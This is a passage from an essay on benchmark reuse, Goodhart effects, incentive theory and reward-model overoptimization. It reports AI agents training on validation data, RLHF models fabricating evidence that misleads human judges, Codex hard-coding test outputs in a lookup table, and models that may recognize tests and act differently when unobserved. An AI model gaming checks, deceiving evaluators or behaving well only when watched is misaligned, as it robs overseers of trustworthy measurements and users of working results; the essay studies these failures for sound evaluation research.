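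Rankings stay much the same when everyone's score is inflated by about the same amount. They are less reliable when developers have unequal access to the test, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents for Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that some companies privately tested many variants of a model before release and published only the best result. The site also showed voters closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, so the makers of closed models collected more data about what voters like.

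If a company tests 20 equally good variants and publishes the best result, its published score will be, on average, about 1.9 standard errors higher than that of an equally good rival that tests only one. When scores are close, this is enough to change the ranking.

Chatbot Arena gets new questions all the time, so a company can't memorize them, but it can still publish its luckiest variant or learn the voters' tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the second effect as overfitting to the dynamics of the site at the expense of general quality. A larger sample wouldn't remove this effect, because a model that has learned to please these voters will go on pleasing them. The paper suggests that some of the problems may have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large providers, and that reasonable changes could restore trust in the rankings.

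### Why ordinary reuse did so little damage

The worst-case bounds describe an opponent who extracts as much information as possible from every score. Ordinary researchers mostly don't do this, and there are several explanations for why that protects the test.

- Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer than a thousand independent draws. Bertran and colleagues credit this explanation to Mania and colleagues (2019).
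- One option is often clearly the best. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs by Fregonara and colleagues, picking on the test set gained nothing, nearly always because the validation set had picked the same settings. In Russo and Zou's terms, the choice used little information about the noise.
- Researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves, as Blum and Hardt point out.
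- Good methods are short to describe. A recipe that fits in a sentence can't contain much about the accidents of a particular test set.

Bertran and colleagues tested the last explanation with AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude, which did machine learning research on eight datasets. Each agent revised its model for up to several hundred rounds and saw a validation score after each. Its scores on a second set, which it never saw, stayed close to the validation scores throughout. The researchers then had a fresh agent rebuild the models from a description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), with no access to the validation data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's score or beat it. Replacing the numerical score with a single bit, improved or not improved, didn't hurt the agents' results.

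### Stronger search

None of these protections is guaranteed, and a stronger search can remove most of them. Fregonara and colleagues warn that random search is a weak way to exploit a test, and that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps. Raising the number of attempts from 30 to 100 in one experiment made no meaningful difference, but they didn't try much larger searches.

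The protection from reacting only to clear improvements also depends on having a single ranking. Language models now compete on many tasks, and a model can be the best at coding, at translation or under some weighting of the two. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that each extra criterion gives developers more ways to set a record, and that every record releases information about the hidden items. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k to stay reliable over k submissions. Once the number of criteria is itself about log k, the test set must grow with √k in the worst case, as it would without the Ladder.

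They then attacked four real collections of language-model tests. Their "models" were random rules that sent each question to one of two existing language models, and the final entry was a majority vote of the rules that had scored well. When the attack received only an overall score, and only for entries that set a new record, the final entry falsely took first place in 1% to 76% of trials, depending on the collection. When it received scores on separate tasks, but only for entries that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final entry falsely took first place in 88% to 100% of trials. The final entry never came first on questions that the attack hadn't used. These attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

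A capable agent may not bother with such statistics if it can reach the test items. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the agents often trained on it. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. The same agents could be harmless or destructive depending on their instructions and access, so the good record of ordinary reuse is weak evidence of what happens when a search process has strong incentives and can see the items. I expect that record to hold for a few hundred attempts at a hidden test with one overall score, but I would not rely on it for tens of thousands of attempts with detailed feedback.

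The short descriptions also helped detect overfitting. A fresh agent given only a 128-token summary and no validation data failed to reproduce the score for all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but for only 6 of the other 64. However, this method detects only gains that depend on particular test items. It would miss a strategy such as "write longer answers and flatter the reader", which fits easily into 128 tokens and could win a fresh agent the same votes.

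## Announced, secret and random checks in incentive theory

The leaderboard attacks in the last section used only scores the attacker had already received. People also react to checks that haven't happened yet. A teacher plans lessons around next summer's exam, and a driver slows down because there might be a police car around the bend. How well a check works on people therefore depends on what they know about it in advance and how much they could lose.

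### Strong pay for a measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Critics would rather pay a fixed salary, because they expect teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

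Suppose a teacher divides her time between teaching basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. She finds both equally tiring. On a fixed salary, she is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she splits them, so she does what the school asks. Even a small bonus for test scores makes an hour on basic skills pay more than an hour on higher-order thinking, so she moves all her time to basic skills. She may now work 45 hours, but her students get no lessons in higher-order thinking.

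Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a building contractor who can finish on time, which the homeowner can measure, or take care over details, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract that pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance sets the rate at zero. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, and however accurately the homeowner measures lateness.

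When the two tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worth paying. The best rate is

bonus rate = (B₁ − s × B₂) ÷ (1 + a term for risk)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and s is how much effort leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The risk term grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8, and ignore risk. If s is one half, the best rate is 6, and if s is 1, it is 2. If B₂ is 12 and s is 1, the formula gives −2, so the school would ideally pay less for higher scores. But if the tasks help each other, s is negative and the bonus should be larger than the measured task alone would justify.

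The argument for weak incentives assumes that people do some unmeasured work without extra pay. If the teacher would never teach thinking skills on a fixed salary, removing the bonus gains nothing. Another remedy is to split the job between one teacher who covers basic skills with a strong bonus and another who covers thinking skills on a fixed salary, but this works only if the tasks can be separated.

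Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite studies of fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their outlets, paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. The model can explain this difference because a franchisee loses money if the outlet's long-term value falls, whereas a manager on a large sales bonus would neglect that value. Other explanations are also possible.

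### Announced and random questions

Some neglected material is easy to test, but one exam can't cover all of it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether students should know in advance what such an exam will cover. He compares this to deciding whether police should tell drivers which roads they patrol.

Take a syllabus of 100 topics and a test with 20 questions, each on a different topic. Learning a topic costs the student 10 units of effort, and missing a question costs 40 units in worse prospects. If the examiner announces the 20 topics, the student learns those and ignores the other 80. If the examiner draws them at random, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so the expected loss from skipping it is only 8. That is less than the cost of learning it, and the student learns nothing. If a missed question costs 60 units, the expected loss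 is 12 and the student learns all 100 topics. The condition for learning everything is

cost of learning a topic < (questions ÷ topics) × loss from a missed question

The examiner can also announce a pool of topics and draw the questions from it. If the loss is 40 and the pool has 79 topics, the expected loss from skipping one rises to just over 10, so the student learns all 79.

| Loss from a missed question | Learned if the examiner announces 20 topics | Learned if the examiner draws from all 100 | Learned with the best pool |
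|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 79 |
| 60 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), gives an example of a pool. On the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80. Police can also concentrate their efforts at particular times. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random periods of unusually heavy surveillance can be part of the policy that minimizes crime.

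Lazear concludes that examiners should tell students who find learning hard exactly what will be tested, but not students who learn easily. In his view, this is why primary schools tell children which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may be told only the general subject. In my example, where all topics are equally hard to learn for all students, announcing exactly 20 topics is best only if learning a topic is almost as great a burden to the student as missing a question. Otherwise, announcing a larger pool works better. When difficulty varies between topics or students, the best pool size depends on how it varies.

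In the middle row, the announced test produces more learning, but its result is much less informative because the student scores 20 out of 20 while knowing a fifth of the syllabus. With random questions, the student knows nothing and scores zero, so the test measures the student's knowledge correctly but fails as an incentive. Lazear finds a similar conflict in tax audits. When auditors are scarce, announcing which deductions they will check stops some of the cheating. Random audits stop none of it, but they catch some cheats and raise more money through fines.

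Random tests can also become predictable. Higher stakes give teachers and students more reason to find out what the examiner tends to ask, and an examiner who always asks about regular polygons has in effect announced the topic. Random selection also gives no incentive to teach or study a topic that is never in the pool. Lazear thinks this problem is minor for basic schooling, because literacy and arithmetic are easy to test. It is the main problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where no possible question measures the neglected task.

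### Hiding the scoring rule

An overseer who measures everything can still hide how much each measure counts. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would choose. Publishing the weights encourages people to focus on the measures that count most. Some American law schools have cut full-time enrollment to raise the median entry scores used in a well-known ranking.

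Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of hiding the weights exceed the drawbacks. In their model, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks, but each worker finds one task easier, and only the worker knows which.

Suppose that in a week a worker can finish 11 units of the easier task, 10 of the harder one, or about 5.2 of each. If the employer pays $50 per unit for both tasks, she earns $550 by doing only the easier one and about $524 by doing equal amounts, so she does only the easier one. Now suppose the employer tosses a coin after the work is done and pays $100 per unit for one task and nothing for the other. Doing only the easier task now earns her either $1,100 or nothing, which still averages $550, while doing equal amounts earns her about $524 for certain. If she dislikes risk enough, she moves towards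 an even split.

The employer doesn't know which task each worker finds harder, so paying more for the harder task doesn't solve the problem. If the employer offers two contracts, each worker is tempted to pick the one that pays more for the task she finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of announced contracts with fixed rates per unit gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

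The coin toss costs money because workers want more pay to accept uncertainty. In the model, announced rates are better for the employer if any of the following is true:

- The employer knows which task each worker finds easier, or every worker finds them equally easy.
- The workers don't dislike risk enough for the coin toss to make them do both tasks.
- The employer's need for balance is no stronger than the workers' preference for their easier task.

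Hidden weights do best when workers only slightly prefer one task or strongly dislike risk, and when measurement errors are small. The employer must also value balance between the tasks highly enough. This comparison covers only simple pay formulas. An employer who could use any formula could announce one that gives workers the same incentives as the coin toss at lower cost. The practical reason to use hidden weights is that a coin toss between two simple rules is much easier to write down and understand than a complicated formula.

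### Manheim's less-flawed metrics

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests that an overseer can keep a metric secret, randomize its weights, or choose it only after people have acted. For example, a university might keep secret which measures will count towards tenure. Some researchers will still try to manipulate the measures they expect, but they will be less confident that doing so will help them.

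A secret metric can still motivate people if they understand the goal. Students who know that an exam is on French history can prepare without seeing the questions, but if they don't know the subject, they have no reason to study anything in particular. Secrecy therefore deprives honest people of some guidance. A hospital that wants to improve its care may need to know which results its inspectors consider poor, but a less conscientious hospital would use the same information to improve only its figures.

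Secret metrics also leak, because each reward gives people a clue about what the overseer measured, and they compare clues. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best if the overseer uses them once and then replaces them, like exam questions. If people need frequent feedback, the metric won't stay secret for long. Overseers may also be corrupt, since managers who are themselves judged on the results may help their staff cheat.

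An overseer who chooses the metric afterwards can see how people tried to game the likely measures, then ignore the ones they distorted. But the feedback comes late, and the people being judged may reasonably suspect that the overseer chose a measure to favor a friend. Manheim would limit this discretion by publishing a list of possible measures in advance and letting the overseer only drop some or change their weights. An uninvolved third party could make the choice, much as some regulators assign auditors at random. Randomized weights may also seem unfair, since two people who did equally good work could receive different rewards by chance.

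Some of his other suggestions reduce optimization pressure rather than information. An overseer can reward people for reaching an adequate standard and give no extra reward for exceeding it, or stop measuring if the distortions do more harm than the incentives do good. Adding measures may also help, but not if people can cheat on all of them in the same way.

### Optimizers that don't anticipate

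People respond to the chance of being checked, so a police patrol can slow down drivers it never stops. This deterrence depends on what drivers believe, so a patrol that nobody suspects doesn't affect their speed until it stops someone. This lack of effect is an advantage if the overseer only wants to measure behavior.

A training process responds only to the scores computed during training and has no such beliefs, so a truly held-out test neither deters bad behavior nor distorts it. The test remains an undistorted measurement, but it doesn't improve the model on anything that training neglects.

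Random checks can affect training only once their results enter the score. Telling the training process that any topic might come up has no effect, but if a developer rewards a model on 20 randomly chosen topics in each round, the model will eventually get rewards for all 100. Hidden weights also lose the advantage that Ederer and colleagues found. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward without penalizing risk, so tossing a coin between two scoring rules has about the same effect in the long run as training on their average. In the two-task example, a model trained this way would do only the easier task.

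The developers, however, do anticipate tests. If they know that a regulator or customer will judge the model on a hidden coding test, they can add more coding exercises to the training data. This may make the model better at coding, or only better at the kind of problem they expect. The hidden test may therefore shape the model through its developers, even if it was never used in training.

A trained model may also have learned to reason about whether someone is testing it, as some recent models do. If it can reliably tell tests from ordinary use, a hidden test works like an announced patrol, and good behavior on the test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. If it can't tell them apart and acts to avoid the consequences of a bad result, random checks might deter it as they deter a driver. The developer would then be measuring how the model behaves when it hasn't ruled out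 being caught, which would be a poor guide to what it would do once it had concluded that nobody was checking.

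## Experiments with a known true reward

Incentive theory predicts how people will distort a measure, but measuring how far a proxy has drifted requires the true score. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually don't have it, because careful human judgments are expensive and it takes many of them to track the true score as it rises and then falls. Some researchers have therefore run experiments in which they choose in advance what counts as the true score, hide it from the optimizer, and measure it as the proxy score rises.

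### A reward model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

1. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. Researchers call this a gold reward model.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher.
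3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences. They were the proxies.
4. The researchers optimized a language model against one of the proxies and recorded both scores along the way.

The experiments used two optimization methods. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Neither method used the gold scores of the optimized answers, so those scores served as a held-out signal.

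The amount of optimization is measurable as KL divergence, which gives, in nats, how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it depends only on n (with natural logarithms):

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves describe the average true score, counted from the original model's average:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

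reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here *a* sets how fast the true score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both depend on the proxy.

In an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
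| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and nobody would generate enough answers to lose all of it. With a worse proxy, the benefit disappears much sooner. If b is 0.5, the gain peaks at about 6 answers and is gone by about 150.

On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. But reinforcement learning also covers distance much more easily, since each adjustment starts from where the last one ended. (The curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

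The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a successful prediction, because some curve chosen afterwards will fit almost any rise and fall. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

Well-behaved noise in the proxy would only have made the gains in true reward smaller than predicted, so the fall suggests another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

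### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were better. a and b changed smoothly enough with the number of parameters for the researchers to predict the peak true score for a proxy of a given size. For reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same and only b fell.

More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many new ones improved it substantially.

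A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, probably because it started from a higher level. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true scores was also almost the same, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, a distance measured by KL divergence. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the true score, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

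They also predicted the effect of stopping at intervals to collect fresh labels and train a new proxy. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds should add b × d × log k to the final true score. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from four to eight. They didn't test this prediction, which depends on a and b staying the same from round to round.

### Why the proxy score can't locate the peak

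The proxy score rises both before and after the true score peaks. Suppose the proxy score equals d, so that a developer sees the same straight line whatever the true score does. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true score peaks at d = 2.5, and the developer should stop there. If b is 0.1, it peaks at d = 5, and if b is zero, it never falls. The developer can't work out where to stop from the KL divergence alone either, because the right stopping point depends on b.

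In this idealized case, two gold measurements would be enough to find a and b. If the true score is 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2, then a − b = 0.8 and a − 2b = 0.6, which gives a = 1 and b = 0.2. The developer can then predict that the true score will peak at d = 2.5 before reaching that point. Real measurements are noisy, so a developer would need more than two, but a held-out signal can be useful even if it is too expensive to use throughout training.

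These curves average over many prompts, and single answers are much more erratic. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers generated | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

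The tornado's proxy score was almost four times the sponge's. Someone watching only that score would have taken the change for a large improvement.

### How far to optimize with a given amount of data

One early attempt to avoid the fall was to use ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) credits ensembles with reducing the damage, but Eisenstein and colleagues had found by 2023 that they don't eliminate it. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in direct preference methods, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

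What the 2022 experiment lacked was a rule connecting the amount of preference data to the amount of optimization it can support. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

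The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. K limits the gain because a model that has changed little can't have become very selective. This bound has the same form as Russo and Zou's limit on selection bias. M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so they can do no better than picking the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log N.

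Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt. The second quantity is then log 601, or 6.4 nats, and the gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations. Best-of-n reaches 6.4 nats at about 1,600 answers, and generating more can't raise the limit. With 3 million comparisons, the limit rises to 4.2 standard deviations, and best-of-n can use about 16,000 answers. Ten times the data therefore raises the useful number of answers per prompt about tenfold, but raises the limit on the gain by only about 17%.

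Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Developers can use this result to adjust K as their data grows, but not to choose K the first time, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. The formula also levels off where Gao's curves turn down. In the ideal case, the proxy makes perfect use of the comparisons and excess optimization is merely wasted, whereas a trained proxy can give high scores to bad answers unlike any in its training data.

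To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 80.3% for one proportional to the square root of M. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M was more clearly the better fit when the labels had no noise. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the two logarithmic curves were again hard to tell apart. The exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns, which appeared in every setting. The experiment also tested mainly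 the part about data, and it reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the rewards.

### A more accurate proxy can be a worse one to train on

Developers without a gold model often judge a proxy by how well it predicts preferences on comparisons it wasn't trained on. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies that scored equally well on this test would hold up equally well under optimization. They found weak evidence for this, but a newer experiment gives a reason for caution.

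Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. Some of the proxies wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing models trained with verdict-only proxies reached higher peak gold scores.

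Further training could also make a proxy more accurate but less useful. One reasoning proxy agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, yet the earlier version was better to train on. Raychev and colleagues can't say whether reasoning caused this, because the two kinds of proxy were also trained differently. The results still give reason to be cautious about the held-out test, which measured accuracy on human-written stories, while the proxies judged what the optimized models wrote.

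Larger proxies generally helped, even when they were larger than the model they were training. Which proxy worked better could also depend on when training stopped. With one reasoning proxy trained as a judge, the gold rating of the stories peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a proxy with no special training as a judge had produced a model rated 542, though a developer who stopped at the peak would have preferred the trained proxy.

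### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

In all these experiments, a model replaces the human judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead used real people and tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program.

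For the reading task, panels of three to five people with no time limit supplied the right answers. For the programming task, a solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, about 34 on average. The evaluators saw neither the right answers nor the tests, and they judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
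|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer, and the programs became harder to read. The evaluators hadn't become lazy, since they spent at least as much time on the answers as before.

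If the researchers had measured only approval, this would have looked like progress. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often spot a bad model by reading a few of its answers, but here the answers could fool developers in the same way they fooled the evaluators. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had the right answers. When they trained on the right answers instead of the proxy, correctness improved, and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

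They also tried to detect the errors with a probe. The method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to produce it, but it did no better than chance on the RLHF model. Comparing the outputs with the right answers therefore revealed a problem that both human approval and the probe missed.

### What a re-run found

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) used the original code to re-run the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the proxy score rose and accuracy fell slightly, but the trained model also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

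The code turned out to cut each story off after about 480 tokens, when the stories averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used another language model to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it couldn't check the answers. Since the answering model also usually lacked the information it needed, there was little to reward except a plausible argument.

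Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy score. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. Missing information therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed to the decline.

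Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable justification for hiding the story from the reward model, but a less convincing one for hiding most of it from the model that has to answer the question.

The re-run covered one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so it doesn't show how often people would approve wrong answers after the corrected training. It also casts little doubt on the programming result, although the code cut off about a third of those prompts too. The original figures still show that training can raise approval while making people worse at judging a particular model, but they are weak evidence of how common this is. In the reading task, accuracy of about 50% on two-option questions showed that training had taught the model nothing useful about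 the stories, but outsiders had to read the published code to find out why.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after consulting an AI assistant in a marketplace setting. Paltering, which means misleading someone with selectively chosen truths, did more harm to people's decisions after RLHF than before it, while weasel words did less. This supports the idea that the harmful part of an answer can become subtler, though it isn't a replication of Wen's experiment.

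### Limits of a gold model

A gold model is a learned stand-in for human judgment, so these experiments measure how far one proxy drifts from another. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. On the riddle, their gold model rated "pothole" above "sponge", the answer most people would consider right. In one of the story-writing runs with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A gold model that compares two stories at a time can't detect repetition across the whole set.

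Nobody optimized against the gold models either, so these experiments don't show that they would stay reliable if someone did. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate even the proxy on purpose, and they warned that the curves may not hold for models that can. A developer who trained on the gold score would need another held-out signal to find the new peak.

Using the gold score to choose a stopping point already weakly optimizes for that score. As with any reused hidden test, the chosen version's score will be slightly too high, and rescoring it on new prompts removes that error. But developers who use the same gold model to choose the proxy, the training settings and the stopping point for one model after another also select for whatever the gold model happens to score highly, and new prompts don't correct for that.

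Raychev and colleagues also used a larger language model as a second judge. It compared stories on 80 prompts from the versions with the highest gold scores in two of their settings. The gold model had clearly favored the stories from the verdict-only proxies, but with the second judge they won 42 of the 80 comparisons, which is compatible with a modest advantage or none. The second judge came from the same model family as the first, so even a clear win could have reflected a preference the two models shared.

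## Hidden test suites for AI-written code

Computer programs allow a more direct check than a gold reward model does, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Programmers do this with automated tests, which feed the program an input and compare the result with the right answer. AI coding agents write, run and revise programs with little supervision, and they can produce more code than people have time to read. The share of tests passed therefore becomes a proxy for the true target, which is a program that does its job.

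An evaluator can check this proxy by keeping some tests back. The agent gets a description of the program and a visible set of tests, and works until the program passes them. The evaluator then runs the finished program on a second set that the agent has never seen. If the program passes all the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap is 40 points. (A program that fails everything has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the two pass rates.)

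### Patches that fit only the given tests

Researchers used this method on automatic program repair before language models could write much code. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. It tries many small changes, called patches, and keeps one that makes every test pass. GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only 2.

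For 37 of the 55 defects, the reported patches didn't give the right outputs on the original tests, because some test scripts checked only that the program had ended without an error code. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. Some patches opened security holes. Qi and colleagues also built a tool that only removes functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects.

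Other researchers had asked programmers to work with some of GenProg's patches and found them at least as easy to maintain as human-written ones. The questions were about maintenance, and the programmers' answers didn't show that the patches were wrong.

The same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, criticized the habit of using one set of tests both to repair a program and to judge the repair. The study used small student programs with two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and the other to judge it. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests they were given, and the tools did no worse than these novices.

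The hidden tests were better at exposing bad patches than at helping produce good ones. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with added tests that exposed its incorrect patches, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg couldn't make the changes needed to fix these defects correctly. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 bugs, where extra computer-generated tests changed the patches but didn't reliably make incorrect ones correct.

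### Hidden tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to modern coding agents. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each visible test checks one feature, while each hidden test combines several. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test checks all three in one query. The written description already requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both suites, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

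Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models. Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. They fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores, which only one run in ten exceeds. The line rises 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The line fits loosely (R² = 0.21), so size alone poorly predicts the gap on a given task.

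One of the largest gaps came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and looked up the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

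If the developers had used the hidden scores to choose between the two programs, they would have kept the real compiler. But if they made thousands of choices this way, they would be optimizing for the hidden suite too, and it would no longer be an independent check.

Deliberate tricks like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as separate code that didn't share information with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

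Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The gap for Anthropic's agent Claude Code stayed between 43 and 48 points with all three search methods.

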